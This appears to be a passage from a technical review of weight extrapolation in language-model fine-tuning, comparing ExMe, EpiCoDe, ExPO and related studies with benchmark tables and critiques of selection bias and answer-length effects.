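1. Fine-tune a pre-trained model on general instructions, save checkpoints along the way and keep the two with the highest average benchmark scores.
2. Extrapolate from the pre-trained weights through each of these checkpoints, with λ = 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, and keep the best result for each.
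3. Average the two extrapolated models with weights β and 1 − β, trying β from 0.1 to 0.9, and keep the best.

Write Δ1 and Δ2 for the updates of the two checkpoints, and λ1 and λ2 for their multipliers. The final model is then

θ0 + βλ1Δ1 + (1 − β)λ2Δ2

The two coefficients add up to a number between λ1 and λ2. This sum is above 1, so the averaging in stage 3 does not cancel the extrapolation.

Lin and colleagues applied this to four openly released models with between 7 and 14 billion weights. The training data were 52,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4, in Chinese for the two Qwen models and in English for the other two. Each model took five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and questions from China's university entrance exam. These are the average scores:

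| Model | Best SFT checkpoint | Two checkpoints merged, no extrapolation | Best extrapolated model (λ) | ExMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68.10 | 68.23 | 70.92 (1.5) | 71.33 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 69.61 | 69.67 | 71.76 (1.3) | 72.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.60 | 42.02 | 42.20 (1.3) | 42.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 48.58 | 48.53 | 48.79 (1.5) | 49.09 |

Extrapolation alone added 2.82, 2.15, 0.60 and 0.21 points to the best trained checkpoint. This was most of ExMe's gain for the Qwen models and a little under half for the other two. Lin and colleagues extrapolated eight checkpoints. Some λ raised the average for all but one, a Mistral checkpoint, and four improved at every λ tried.

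The averages hide how narrow the gains were. In each of the four models, a single benchmark supplied more than the whole gain from extrapolation, and the other four together went down slightly:

- Qwen2-7B rose from 42.8% to 58.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, while its average on the rest fell from 74.4% to 74.1%.
- Qwen1.5-14B rose from 67.6% to 80.2% on the entrance-exam questions and fell from 70.1% to 69.7% on the rest.
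- For Llama and Mistral the benchmark was HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, and the gains amounted to seven and four extra problems solved.

The training data were general instructions rather than mathematics lessons, so a 15-point gain in grade-school mathematics probably doesn't reflect new mathematical skill. The pre-trained Qwen2-7B scored only 22% on that test, and SFT nearly doubled its score. One explanation is that SFT mainly taught the model to format its answers so that the scoring program recognises them, and extrapolation strengthened this effect. Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

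They also chose the checkpoints, the multipliers and β using the same benchmarks on which they reported the final scores. The column for merging without extrapolation gives a rough idea of how much this selection can raise scores, because it also shows the best of several attempts. Its scores are at most 0.42 points above the best checkpoint. The Qwen gains are much larger, but Llama's gain of 0.60 points is only slightly larger and Mistral's 0.21 is smaller.

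Lin and colleagues also plotted accuracy on single benchmarks against λ for Llama-3-8B and a two-billion-weight Gemma model. On benchmarks where fine-tuning had raised accuracy, accuracy rose further past λ = 1 and then fell. The largest gains were 5.49 points for Llama and 2.44 for Gemma, both on HumanEval. Fine-tuning had lowered Gemma's accuracy on two other benchmarks, and it kept falling as λ grew. Losses also grew on some of the knowledge tests. For example, Qwen2-7B scored 83.1% on CMMLU, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, before fine-tuning, 80.7% after it and 79.9% at λ = 1.5. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) also reports that extrapolation after training against a judge model increased the losses in finding answers within a passage.

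### EpiCoDe: extrapolating from one epoch to the next

In *EpiCoDe*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) started the line at a later point. They focused on tasks with little labelled data, where they expected fine-tuning to leave a model under-trained. They fine-tuned each of four chat models, which had already learned to follow instructions, for two epochs, or two passes through the training data. The weights after the first epoch served as θ0 and those after the second as θ1. EpiCoDe then adds contrastive decoding, which adjusts the extrapolated model's token scores by comparing them with those of θ1.

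The three tasks were in Chinese: true-or-false legal questions, a translation of GSM8K, and logic questions from the civil service exam. The training sets had 17,664, 7,471 and 12,672 examples. For each task, Tao and colleagues tried 20 values of λ between 1.0001 and 1.8, chose one on a development set and measured accuracy on separate test questions. They trained every model ten times with different random seeds. Scoring the extrapolated model without contrastive decoding isolates the effect of extrapolation (average accuracy over the three tasks, in %):

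| Model | After two epochs | Extrapolation only | Full EpiCoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 49.76 | 50.48 | 50.79 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 52.17 | 53.12 | 53.48 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 64.27 | 64.95 | 65.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 54.68 | 55.77 | 58.53 |

Extrapolation alone added between 0.68 and 1.09 points. It improved 102 of the 120 runs, and the ten-run average rose for every pair of model and task except DeepSeek on mathematics, where it fell by 0.17 points. These gains are smaller than those for ExMe's Qwen models but better supported, because the test questions were not used to choose λ and the result held across seeds.

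Tao and colleagues also divided the legal questions into three equal groups by the length of the fine-tuned model's answers. For three of the models, extrapolation added 1.02 to 1.67 points on the questions with the longest answers and at most 0.26 on those with the shortest. They treat answer length as a sign of difficulty, but longer answers also contain more tokens at which a small change in the weights can alter the outcome. Difficulty may therefore not be the reason for the larger gains.

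The multipliers were surprisingly small. On the logic questions, average accuracy changed with λ as follows:

| λ | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.22 | 52.68 | 66.67 | 53.45 |
| 1.0001–1.0008 | 57.58 | 52.87 | 67.19 | 54.00 |
| 1.001–1.008 | 58.39 | 53.43 | 66.90 | 55.11 |
| 1.01–1.08 | 57.29 | 52.99 | 66.82 | 55.10 |
| 1.1–1.8 | 57.06 | 51.38 | 66.53 | 54.20 |

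Three of the four models did worse with multipliers in the range that ExMe used than with no extrapolation. The best range was 1.001 to 1.008 for three of the models and even lower for Qwen2-7B.

These numbers are hard to explain by under-training. One epoch of the logic data is 99 training steps, so a λ of 1.001 to 1.008 moves the weights by less than one average step. If the model needed more training, a single additional step should have helped about as much, and moving ten times as far should have helped more. But DeepSeek gained 1.17 points in the band from 1.001 to 1.008 and only 0.07 in the next band up. Perhaps almost any tiny change to the weights alters some answers, and the search over λ selects changes that happen to help. The separate development and test sets should remove most of that bias, though, so this explanation is also incomplete. Moving the weights the same small distance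 in random directions, as Kiss and colleagues did with image classifiers, would help settle the question, but Tao and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Why the starting checkpoint matters

ExMe's line starts at the pre-trained model and EpiCoDe's starts partway through fine-tuning, so the same λ scales different changes in the weights. Suppose again that a model has two weights, which are (1.0, 2.0) before fine-tuning, (1.4, 1.9) after one epoch and (1.5, 1.7) after two. At λ = 1.5, the line from the pre-trained model leads to (1.75, 1.55), while the line from the first epoch leads to (1.55, 1.6). The first weight changed mostly in the first epoch, so the line from the pre-trained model moves it 0.25 past its fine-tuned value, and the line from the first epoch moves it only 0.05 past.

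Extrapolating from the pre-trained model therefore amplifies everything fine-tuning changed, including what the model learned early, such as how to format an answer. This can help a lot when the pre-trained model loses marks for formatting, but it can also worsen any loss of general knowledge. Extrapolating from an intermediate checkpoint amplifies only what was still changing late in the run. EpiCoDe's models could already follow instructions before the first epoch, so they had less to gain from better formatting.

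The same λ also corresponds to different distances on the two lines. If the weights moved at a steady pace during training, λ = 1.5 would correspond to three epochs on the line from the pre-trained model and two and a half on the line from the first-epoch checkpoint.

The difference between two late checkpoints is also likely to be a noisier guide. Each training step depends on a random batch of examples, and much of this randomness averages out over a whole run. Less of it averages out between neighbouring checkpoints, and the useful movement is usually smaller. Ilharco and colleagues found that the direction from the pre-trained model settles early, but the changes within the last epoch may point in a different direction.

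None of these experiments compared the two starting points on the same training run, so the difference between ExMe's multipliers and EpiCoDe's could also come from the models, the data or the values tried. Lin and colleagues, for example, tested no values between 1 and 1.1.

### Sweeps of a single update in 2026

LoRA keeps the update separate from the original weights and multiplies it by a scaling factor, so changing λ takes only one setting. Hu, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Reasoning-Oriented Post-Training and Inference-Time LoRA Rescaling for Audio-Dependent Question Answering*, used this to sweep four systems that answer multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. They trained with a scaling factor of 4, so dividing their values by 4 gives λ. The accuracies are in %:

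| System | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | Best λ above 0 | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, free-form reasoning | 55.38 | 58.93 | 0.5 | 61.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, structured reasoning | 54.39 | 58.93 | 1 | 58.93 |
| MOSS-Audio, answers in full | 66.02 | 58.18 | 0.125 | 67.02 |
| MOSS-Audio, answers by letter | 67.70 | 60.36 | 0.25 | 67.52 |

Extrapolation helped none of these systems. Both Qwen systems lost accuracy when the multiplier became too large. They had also undergone reinforcement learning after SFT, so their updates combine the two stages. The MOSS-Audio systems had only SFT, which lowered their accuracy, and moving most of the way back to the original weights restored it. Training had improved the first Qwen system by 3.55 points, but applying half the update worked better than applying all of it. Fine-tuning can therefore improve a model and still move it past the best point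 on the line, which is consistent with the quadratic model. Hu and colleagues chose the best λ using the same questions on which they report results, so the exact gains are probably slightly too high.

*Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) covers 24 LoRA checkpoints but allows only five multipliers, from 0 to 1. Its rule picks the largest λ that keeps regressions below a set limit on calibration questions, whether or not accuracy peaks there. The rule picked 1 for 17 checkpoints, 0.75 for six and 0.5 for one, but because it favors large multipliers by design, these picks are weak evidence that values above 1 would help. Using 0.75 for every checkpoint instead gave an average accuracy only 0.38 points lower, which is within the margin of error. Since accuracy is this flat just below 1, I see little reason to expect a large gain just above it.

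Accuracy can also rise along a line without the model getting better at the task. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) moved small language models along the gradient of one task's loss, which is a different line from a fine-tuning update. With Pythia-410M, the largest step downhill raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 47.5% to 72.9%. The same step uphill lowered it to about 27%. In a sample of 59 questions, these scores are 43 right and 16 right, which add up to 59. A model that answered "yes" to everything at one end and "no" to everything at the other would produce this pattern. On a task of judging sentiment, the largest downhill step lowered the same model's accuracy by 39 points. Anyone who sweeps λ on a classifier should therefore check the distribution of its answers as well as its accuracy.

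Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, found a more favourable result by letting the multiplier vary within a single answer. They fine-tuned three Qwen models with LoRA, froze the update, and added small gates that set a separate λ for each token in each part of the network. They trained the gates to make the model's next-token predictions more confident, without using the correct tokens as labels. They tried 42 ranges for λ, with lower limits from −6 to 0 and upper limits from 1 to 6. Widening the range from 0–1 to 0–6 improved code generation in all three models. With the best range, average code scores rose from 30.2%, 43.2% and 45.7% for plain LoRA to 34.7%, 47.4% and 47.3%, but they chose that range using the test benchmarks. In mathematics, the gates beat plain LoRA even when λ could not exceed 1, and allowing negative multipliers brought a further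 gain. Extrapolation may thus help for some tokens and parts of the network while others need less of the update. A single λ for the whole model cannot provide this, but the gates require additional training.

### Whether more training would do the same

A sweep shows where accuracy peaks on one line, for one task and one training run. A peak at λ = 1.3 means that the run stopped short of the best point on that line, but a longer or better-tuned run might not have.

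The most obvious alternative to extrapolation is a higher learning rate. In one step of plain gradient descent, the update is Δ = −ηg, where η is the learning rate and g the gradient. Multiplying it by λ gives −(λη)g, the same update as training with a learning rate λ times as high. Over many steps the results differ, because a higher learning rate changes the weights at which each later gradient is computed. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish giving some tokens more weight during training, which changes the training path, from rescaling a finished update, which does not.

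ExMe and EpiCoDe leave this comparison mostly open. Lin and colleagues measured their gains against the best saved checkpoints, which accounts for when a run is stopped but not for a different learning rate or a longer schedule. Tao and colleagues compared their extrapolated models with the second epoch and did not train for a third. The same doubt applies when the best λ is below 1. The MOSS-Audio systems that Hu and colleagues scaled back to an eighth or a quarter of their update might have needed only a lower learning rate.

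A fair test would be to train with several learning rates and training lengths, choose the best run on a development set, and extrapolate from that run. If the gain disappeared, extrapolation after SFT would still be a way to make up for a poorly tuned run that takes little compute, but ordinary tuning could achieve the same accuracy.

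## Controlled experiments on preference training

One group has done much of this comparison for preference training. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, the first version of their ExPO paper, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one model for different lengths of time and at different learning rates, then extrapolated from each result. The final version, published in July 2025, adds experiments on what makes an update worth extrapolating.

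### Stopping early and extrapolating

Every run started from the same SFT version of Zephyr-7B and used DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had labelled the better one. One full pass through the data takes 478 steps of 128 pairs each. Zheng and colleagues compared a full pass with runs 10, 20 and 40% as long. The earlier version of the paper also includes a 5% run.

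For each run, they chose λ by reward-model scores on 1,000 instructions from outside the training data. The final test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from a GPT-4 baseline. The length-controlled (LC) win rate estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. All win rates are in %:

| Share of full training | Best λ | Raw win rate, λ = 1 | Raw win rate, best λ | LC win rate, λ = 1 | LC win rate, best λ |
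|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (SFT model) | – | 4.7 | – | 8.7 | – |
| 5% | 26 | 5.0 | 11.5 | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 5.9 | 17.9 | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 8.6 | 22.7 | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 12.1 | 17.7 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 14.7 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 20.2 |

Extrapolation helped every run. The 20% model gained the most, 8.4 points after length control. It finished 4.0 points above the fully trained model, but only 1.1 points above the extrapolated version of that model. For models of similar size, *AlphaPO* (2025) gives standard deviations of 1.25 to 1.47 points for AlpacaEval 2 win rates, so the 1.1-point lead could easily be noise, while the 4.0-point lead probably isn't. Stopping early and extrapolating saved computation but did not clearly beat extrapolating from the full run.

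The 20% run took 2.5 GPU hours. The search for λ tried five multipliers and took another half hour, bringing the total to about 3 GPU hours, compared with 12 for the full run. The search fits on a single 24-gigabyte GPU, whereas the training used eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

But that total counts only the run that worked best. After extrapolation, the 10% and 40% models reached 16.3% and 16.6%, slightly below the 17.3% of the fully trained model without extrapolation. Someone who stopped at either point would have saved time and got a model that was about as good or a little worse. They couldn't have known from the experiment in advance to stop at 20%. The search was also short partly because the earlier search on the 10% model had shown roughly where to look.

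The weak result at 40% is hard to explain. Zheng and colleagues suspect that by then the model had learned shortcuts from the data, especially that preferred answers tend to be longer. But the fully trained model had more opportunity to learn the same shortcuts, and extrapolating from it worked better. The dip also depends on the measure. In the earlier version's reward-model scores, the extrapolated 40% and 100% models are nearly equal, at 5.80 and 5.81, and only the 20% model is clearly higher, at 6.08.

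### How far was too far

In the search records, scores sometimes fell quickly past the best λ. The 10% model was less sensitive to λ, and both λ = 6 and λ = 11 clearly beat no extrapolation. For the 20% model, λ = 3.5 was best and λ = 3 was also much better than no extrapolation, but λ = 5 was worse than no extrapolation. For the 40% model, λ = 1.5 was best, and λ = 1.6 was already worse than no extrapolation.

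This drop is steeper than the quadratic model predicts. A quadratic that peaks at λ = 1.5 returns to its λ = 1 level at λ = 2, and one that peaks at λ = 3.5 returns to it at λ = 6. Both models fell below that level sooner. Overshooting is therefore riskier than undershooting by the same amount, at least for this model.

Answers also grew longer as λ rose. Rewards generally peaked when answers averaged 500 to 600 tokens, and longer answers brought no lasting improvement. In the 40% model, even a small extrapolation made answers much longer. Wang and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in RLVR, which they attribute to errors in the estimated direction that grow with the multiplier.

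The length of the run does not by itself predict the best λ. If the weights moved in a straight line at a steady pace, a model trained for 20% of the steps would need λ = 5 to reach the end of the full run. Multiplying each best λ by the share of training completed shows how far along this hypothetical path the best model lies, where 1 is the end of the full run. The result is 1.3 for the 5% run, 0.9 for the 10% run, 0.7 for the 20% run, 0.6 for the 40% run and 1.3 for the full run.

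The first three numbers are a little below 1, which suggests that extrapolating from a short run mostly makes up for the missing training. But aiming for the end of the full run fails as a rule for choosing λ. It would give λ = 5 for the 20% model and λ = 2.5 for the 40% model, both larger than values that already did harm. The product also falls between the 5% and 40% models and then doubles for the 100% model, which a single target point on the path can't explain.

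The assumption of a steady pace is also doubtful. The training log for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full*, the fully trained model in these experiments, includes the reward margin, which measures how much more DPO has favoured the preferred answers over the rejected ones. On held-out pairs, the margin had reached 47% of its final value by step 100, or 21% of the run, and 84% by step 200.

If the margin grew in proportion to λ, the best extrapolated 20% model would have about 1.6 times the margin of the fully trained model, and the 40% model about 1.3 times. By this measure, both have gone well past the end of the full run. The 1.6 is probably too high, because the learning rate was still near its peak at step 100 of the full run, while a separate 20% run on the same type of schedule would already have lowered it almost to zero. Still, whether extrapolation catches up with training or overtakes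 it depends on whether progress is measured in steps or in changes to the outputs.

### Training longer or faster is not the same as going further

As with SFT, the gain might only make up for a learning rate that was too low. Zheng and colleagues tested this by retraining the 20% model on the same data with higher learning rates, or for two or three epochs instead of one.

With the default settings, the 20% model's average reward was 4.37 before extrapolation (λ = 1) and 6.08 at the best λ. Higher learning rates and extra epochs both raised the reward before extrapolation somewhat, but neither brought it to 6.08, even after extrapolation with its own best λ. Both changes made the direction worse for extrapolation.

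This result distinguishes extrapolation from training longer or at a higher learning rate, which the SFT studies could not do. Extrapolation continues in the direction of a short run at a lower learning rate, whereas a model trained longer or at a higher rate can also learn things that it would not have learned in the short run. Zheng and colleagues think this extra learning was mostly overfitting. In their experiments, models trained with higher learning rates or more epochs began to produce much longer answers after only a little extrapolation, without a matching rise in reward.

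The original paper on the model, *Zephyr* (2023), reports that after one epoch of DPO the model ranked the training pairs almost perfectly, a clear sign of overfitting, yet the version trained for three epochs scored best on the chat benchmark MT-Bench. This is compatible with the extrapolation results, because extra epochs can improve a model while making its update less useful to multiply.

The comparison is incomplete because the best learning rate may lie outside the values tried. The penalty strength β also matters. These runs used β = 0.01, but by the relation between λ and the penalty, λ = 3.5 corresponds roughly to training with β = 0.003. A 20% run with that weaker penalty would show whether extrapolation achieves anything that changing the training settings could not.

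### What the update contains

In UltraFeedback, the preferred answers average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. A model can therefore lower its DPO loss partly by learning to write longer answers, and extrapolation will strengthen this tendency along with the other effects of training.

Zheng and colleagues tested the role of length by sorting the training data to favour long answers. Extrapolating the resulting update was less useful. The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affected the result. This is plausible because optimizers such as Adam scale each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, so two optimizers can produce updates in different directions from the same data.

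Hugging Face's log for the full run shows that both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely, which is another side effect. Their average log-probabilities fell by about 105 and 205 respectively. This can happen because DPO only requires the gap between the two answers to grow. The lost probability must have gone to answers outside the training pairs, about which the data contain no judgements. If outputs change roughly in proportion to the weights, extrapolation moves still more probability to those answers. This may be one reason why scores fall so abruptly when λ is too large.

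One response is to extrapolate only part of the update. *LoX* (2025) does this for safety training, to make a model's refusals harder to remove by later fine-tuning. It splits the update to each weight matrix into independent directions, ordered by size. It then finds the smallest number of leading directions that preserve the trained model's resistance to harmful requests, and extrapolates only along those. The same method could in principle leave out a preference for length, but only if length and quality lie along different directions in the weights.

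### Longer answers and the length-controlled score

Length matters because GPT-4, like other language models used as judges, tends to prefer longer answers. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated the 20% model, its average answer grew from 294 to 567 tokens. That is far longer than the preferred answers it was trained on, so imitating their length does not fully explain the increase.

The length-controlled score is meant to remove this advantage. As *SP^2DPO* (2026) explains, a logistic regression estimates how much of each judgement is due to the difference in length, and the win rate is then recalculated with that difference set to zero. This reduces the gain from about 14 points to 8.4 for the 20% model, and from 5.6 to 2.0 for the 40% model. Length therefore accounted for a large part of the raw improvement, but a substantial part remained after the correction.

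How far to trust the remainder depends on the metric. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which introduced the metric, found that its scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. The correction lowered the ranking of open models trained with RLHF the most, which suggests that many of them had benefited from the judge's bias toward longer answers. But a correlation across dozens of different models does not show that the metric accurately compares two versions of one model when the second writes twice as much.

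*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tested a single model, changing only the instruction about answer length, and found length-controlled win rates from 23% to 29%. That six-point range, a measure of the possible error, is smaller than the 20% model's gain of 8.4 points but larger than its 4.0-point lead over the fully trained model. The evidence that extrapolation improved the 20% model is therefore fairly strong, but its lead over full training might come from a more favourable answer length.

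The regression can also go wrong when a model's answers are nearly all long or nearly all short, because there is then little data on how the model would do at other lengths. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this problem for a model whose answers had grown by 1,883 characters on average. The extrapolated 20% model's answers grew by 273 tokens, or somewhat more than 1,000 characters. The correction raised the original model's score from 8.6% to 12.9% and lowered the extrapolated model's from 22.7% to 21.3%. Because the correction was larger for the original model, any serious error is more likely to be in that model's score.

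GPT-4's preferences also affect both training and evaluation, since GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers. The reward model used to choose λ was not used for either task, which helps keep the evaluation independent, but no people rated the answers.

### What the experiments establish about cause

The models at λ = 1 and at a larger λ come from the same two sets of weights, so differences in data, random seed or training schedule cannot explain the change in score. The multiplier must be the cause, apart from the effect of using development instructions to choose λ.

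Comparisons between training runs are less reliable, because Zheng and colleagues give only one score for each setting and repeated DPO runs can vary. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) measured this variation on GSM8K. Three runs of a 1.5-billion-weight model had a standard deviation of 0.61 points, but two runs of a three-billion-weight model scored 16.45% and 12.43%. Differences of that size could account for the odd result at 40%.

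However, the direction of a DPO update may depend very little on the random seed. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds and found that the directions of the DPO updates had a similarity of at least 0.998. With PPO, a reinforcement learning method common in RLHF, the similarity was between 0.87 and 0.93. If the Zephyr runs behaved like these DPO runs, repeating them with other seeds would give nearly the same directions for extrapolation.

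The explanation in terms of a good or bad direction is less well supported than the result. Zheng and colleagues judge the quality of an update by how well it extrapolates, then use that quality to explain why it extrapolated well. The experiment with data sorted by length is an exception, because they changed a known property of the data and observed the effect. An independent test for the other cases would need a measurement of Δ that predicts the gain before anyone builds the extrapolated model.

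All of these controlled runs used one model with seven billion weights and one dataset from 2023. Later work covers more models but does not repeat the design. Liang and colleagues trained pairs of models with DPO, one on the normal preference data and one on the same data with the labels swapped. They then subtracted the second model's weights from the first's and added the difference to the SFT model's weights.

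In Llama-3.1-8B, the helpful and unhelpful updates pointed in largely opposite directions, with a similarity of −0.71. If the two are equally long, adding their difference moves the model about 1.7 times as far along the helpful direction as ordinary DPO does. When the researchers combined helpfulness and harmlessness, using these differences instead of the ordinary updates raised the helpfulness score from 1.45 to 2.00 and the harmlessness score from 1.27 to 3.25. Both scores also rose in the other two models, although helpfulness barely changed in the smallest. Scores peaked when the researchers added about one times the difference, so extrapolation had a limit here too. The difference also points in a different direction from the ordinary update, and the experiment does not separate the effect of changing direction from the effect of moving farther.

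*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a replication by applying λ = 2 after DPO to four newer models, though it extrapolated the outputs instead of the weights. The two models with seven and eight billion weights improved by 8 to 11 points on the length-controlled score, but the two smaller ones got worse.

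## Trials on released models

The controlled runs all started from the same Zephyr-7B SFT model, which might have been unusually easy to extrapolate. To see how widely ExPO works, Zheng and colleagues also applied it to models that other groups had trained and released.

### Twelve chat models from 2023 and 2024

ExPO needs a model's checkpoints from both before and after preference training, which rules out many well-known models. The developers of Llama 2 and 3, Gemma and Qwen released their final chat models but not the SFT checkpoints those models were trained from. Zheng and colleagues therefore chose twelve popular models, with 1.8 to 70 billion weights, whose developers had released both. All twelve came out between late 2023 and spring 2024.

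For each model, the researchers tried four or five multipliers between 1.1 and 1.5 and kept the one with the best average reward-model score on the UltraFeedback development instructions. The reward model had not been used to train any of the twelve models. They then ran evaluations on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. In the table, "iterative DPO" means several rounds of DPO.

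| Model | Training | Chosen λ | LC win rate (%), before → after | MT-Bench, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | DPO | 1.3 | 10.0 → 13.6 | 6.85 → 6.87 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | DPO | 1.1 | 13.2 → 14.0 | 7.02 → 7.06 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | DPO | 1.5 | 10.2 → 11.7 | 6.35 → 6.38 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | DPO | 1.5 | 15.5 → 17.6 | 7.00 → 7.26 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | DPO | 1.5 | 21.2 → 25.7 | 7.79 → 8.03 |
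| Snorkel-7B | iterative DPO | 1.3 | 24.0 → 26.4 | 7.63 → 7.69 |
| Llama3-8B-iter | iterative DPO | 1.3 | 36.0 → 37.8 | 8.08 → 8.45 |
| Starling-7B-alpha | RLHF | 1.2 | 18.3 → 19.5 | 7.82 → 7.91 |
| Starling-7B-beta | RLHF | 1.5 | 25.8 → 26.4 | 8.10 → 8.18 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | RLHF | 1.5 | 4.0 → 4.3 | 5.17 → 5.26 |
| InternLM2-7B | RLHF | 1.5 | 18.3 → 22.7 | 7.72 → 7.80 |
| InternLM2-20B | RLHF | 1.5 | 24.9 → 27.2 | 8.13 → 8.26 |

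Every model improved on both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, most of them only slightly. The median gain was about 2 points on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate and 0.08 on MT-Bench. The largest gains were 4.5 points for the biggest Tulu model and 0.37 for Llama3-8B-iter, respectively. Without length control, the average gain on AlpacaEval was 4.4 points, about twice the length-controlled figure, so longer answers again account for much of the improvement. The gap was largest for InternLM2-20B, which gained 10.1 points without length control and 2.4 with it.

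InternLM2-1.8B, Starling-7B-beta and Zephyr-7B-beta each improved their length-controlled scores by less than one point. These gains are smaller than the standard deviations *AlphaPO* reports for this benchmark, so none of them can be distinguished from noise on its own. But if extrapolation made no difference, each model would be about as likely to get worse as better, and all twelve would improve only about once in 4,000 trials. The evidence for a small average gain is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a gain in any one model.

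The first version of the paper reported that InternLM2-7B gained 0.66 on MT-Bench, the largest of the twelve improvements and one featured in the introduction. The final version corrects the model's score before extrapolation from 7.14 to 7.72, which reduces the gain to 0.08. MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, or 160 marked answers, so a gain of 0.08 amounts to about 13 extra marks over the whole test.

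Seven of the twelve models did best at λ = 1.5, the largest value tried. Testing larger values might have improved their results further, though perhaps by very little, since InternLM2-1.8B and Starling-7B-beta are among the seven.

### What separates large gains from small ones

The length-controlled gains averaged 2.5 points for DPO, 2.1 for iterative DPO and 1.8 for RLHF. I don't think this order shows that training type affects the gain. Gains among the five RLHF models alone range from 0.3 to 4.4 points, and the groups also differ in their data, their size and the models they started from.

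Zephyr-7B-alpha gained 3.6 points and Zephyr-7B-beta gained 0.8, although Hugging Face trained both on UltraFeedback with DPO. The two models started from different SFT checkpoints and used different multipliers, each chosen by search, so these results cannot show why the gains differed.

The three Tulu models come closest to a controlled comparison, because they shared a training process and all ended up with a multiplier of λ = 1.5. Their gains grew with model size, from 1.5 to 2.1 to 4.5 points. The three InternLM2 models also shared a multiplier and had similar training, but the middle-sized model gained the most. Trials like these can show that extrapolation works on more than one kind of model, but not why it works better on some.

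In the final version, Zheng and colleagues added models trained with seven other preference algorithms. Extrapolation improved all of them except the one trained with KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. Because there was only one model per algorithm, the cause could be KTO itself or the settings of that training run.

### Pairs that failed

The count of twelve improvements out of twelve also leaves out the failures, which are reported separately, so it is not a success rate. The most striking failure was Storm-7B, a chat model that had been through repeated rounds of preference training against a reward model. It collapsed at λ = 1.1, the smallest step in the search.

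Other pairs failed because of where the line started. In the first version of the paper, Zheng and colleagues tried four pairs that did not consist of an SFT model and its preference-trained successor, with λ from 1.1 to 1.5:

- From the pre-trained Mistral-7B through its instruction-tuned version, reward scores got worse.
- Between two instruction-tuned Mistral models with different pre-trained bases, the extrapolated model easily collapsed.
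- Between two versions of OpenChat, and between two versions of Gemma-7B's chat model, extrapolation brought no benefit.

In each of the last two pairs, the newer model was probably not trained from the older one, so the two resemble siblings. Extrapolating past the newer model can fail even when it is better than the older one, if the score peaks before λ = 1. The paper's final version revisits extrapolation from a pre-trained model through its SFT successor and reports that the resulting models often collapsed.

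That is hard to reconcile with the results for ExMe. Lin and colleagues extrapolated from pre-trained models through SFT checkpoints, up to λ = 1.5, and usually got a better average score. They argue that SFT should leave more room for extrapolation than preference training does, because preference training starts from a model already close to a good position. Zheng and colleagues argue instead that there is no reason to expect preference scores to keep rising along the SFT update, because SFT does not optimise for human preference.

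Both groups could be right about their own experiments. Lin and colleagues counted correct answers on benchmarks, while Zheng and colleagues scored chat answers with a reward model. Lin and colleagues also did their own fine-tuning, which was fairly light, and a released instruction-tuned model may have had far more fine-tuning.

### Gemma 3 beyond its released weights

The most detailed report of a failure involves a newer model, Gemma-3-12B, which Google released in 2025. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) studied lines from pre-trained models to their released chat versions (this is a different Hu from the one who led the audio study). They report that λ above 1 was catastrophic for performance, and they used only interpolation for the rest of the paper. The finding is based on Gemma-3-12B alone. Its chat version includes all of Google's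 post-training, so the update covers SFT and everything after it.

Five benchmarks measured accuracy: BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), IFEval (following checkable instructions) and the hardest level of MATH (competition problems). The last column gives the expected calibration error on MMLU-Pro. This is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so 0 means perfect calibration.

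| λ | BBH (%) | GPQA (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | IFEval (%) | MATH (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.31 | 34.65 | 42.35 | 19.41 | 16.31 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 61.66 | 35.15 | 44.04 | 46.40 | 43.28 | 0.266 |
| 1 | 63.27 | 33.64 | 39.82 | 77.08 | 55.82 | 0.533 |
| 1.1 | 62.77 | 32.55 | 38.36 | 75.42 | 55.06 | 0.548 |
| 1.2 | 61.73 | 32.30 | 36.69 | 71.35 | 52.79 | 0.565 |
| 1.5 | 57.15 | 29.78 | 29.46 | 58.78 | 33.91 | 0.608 |
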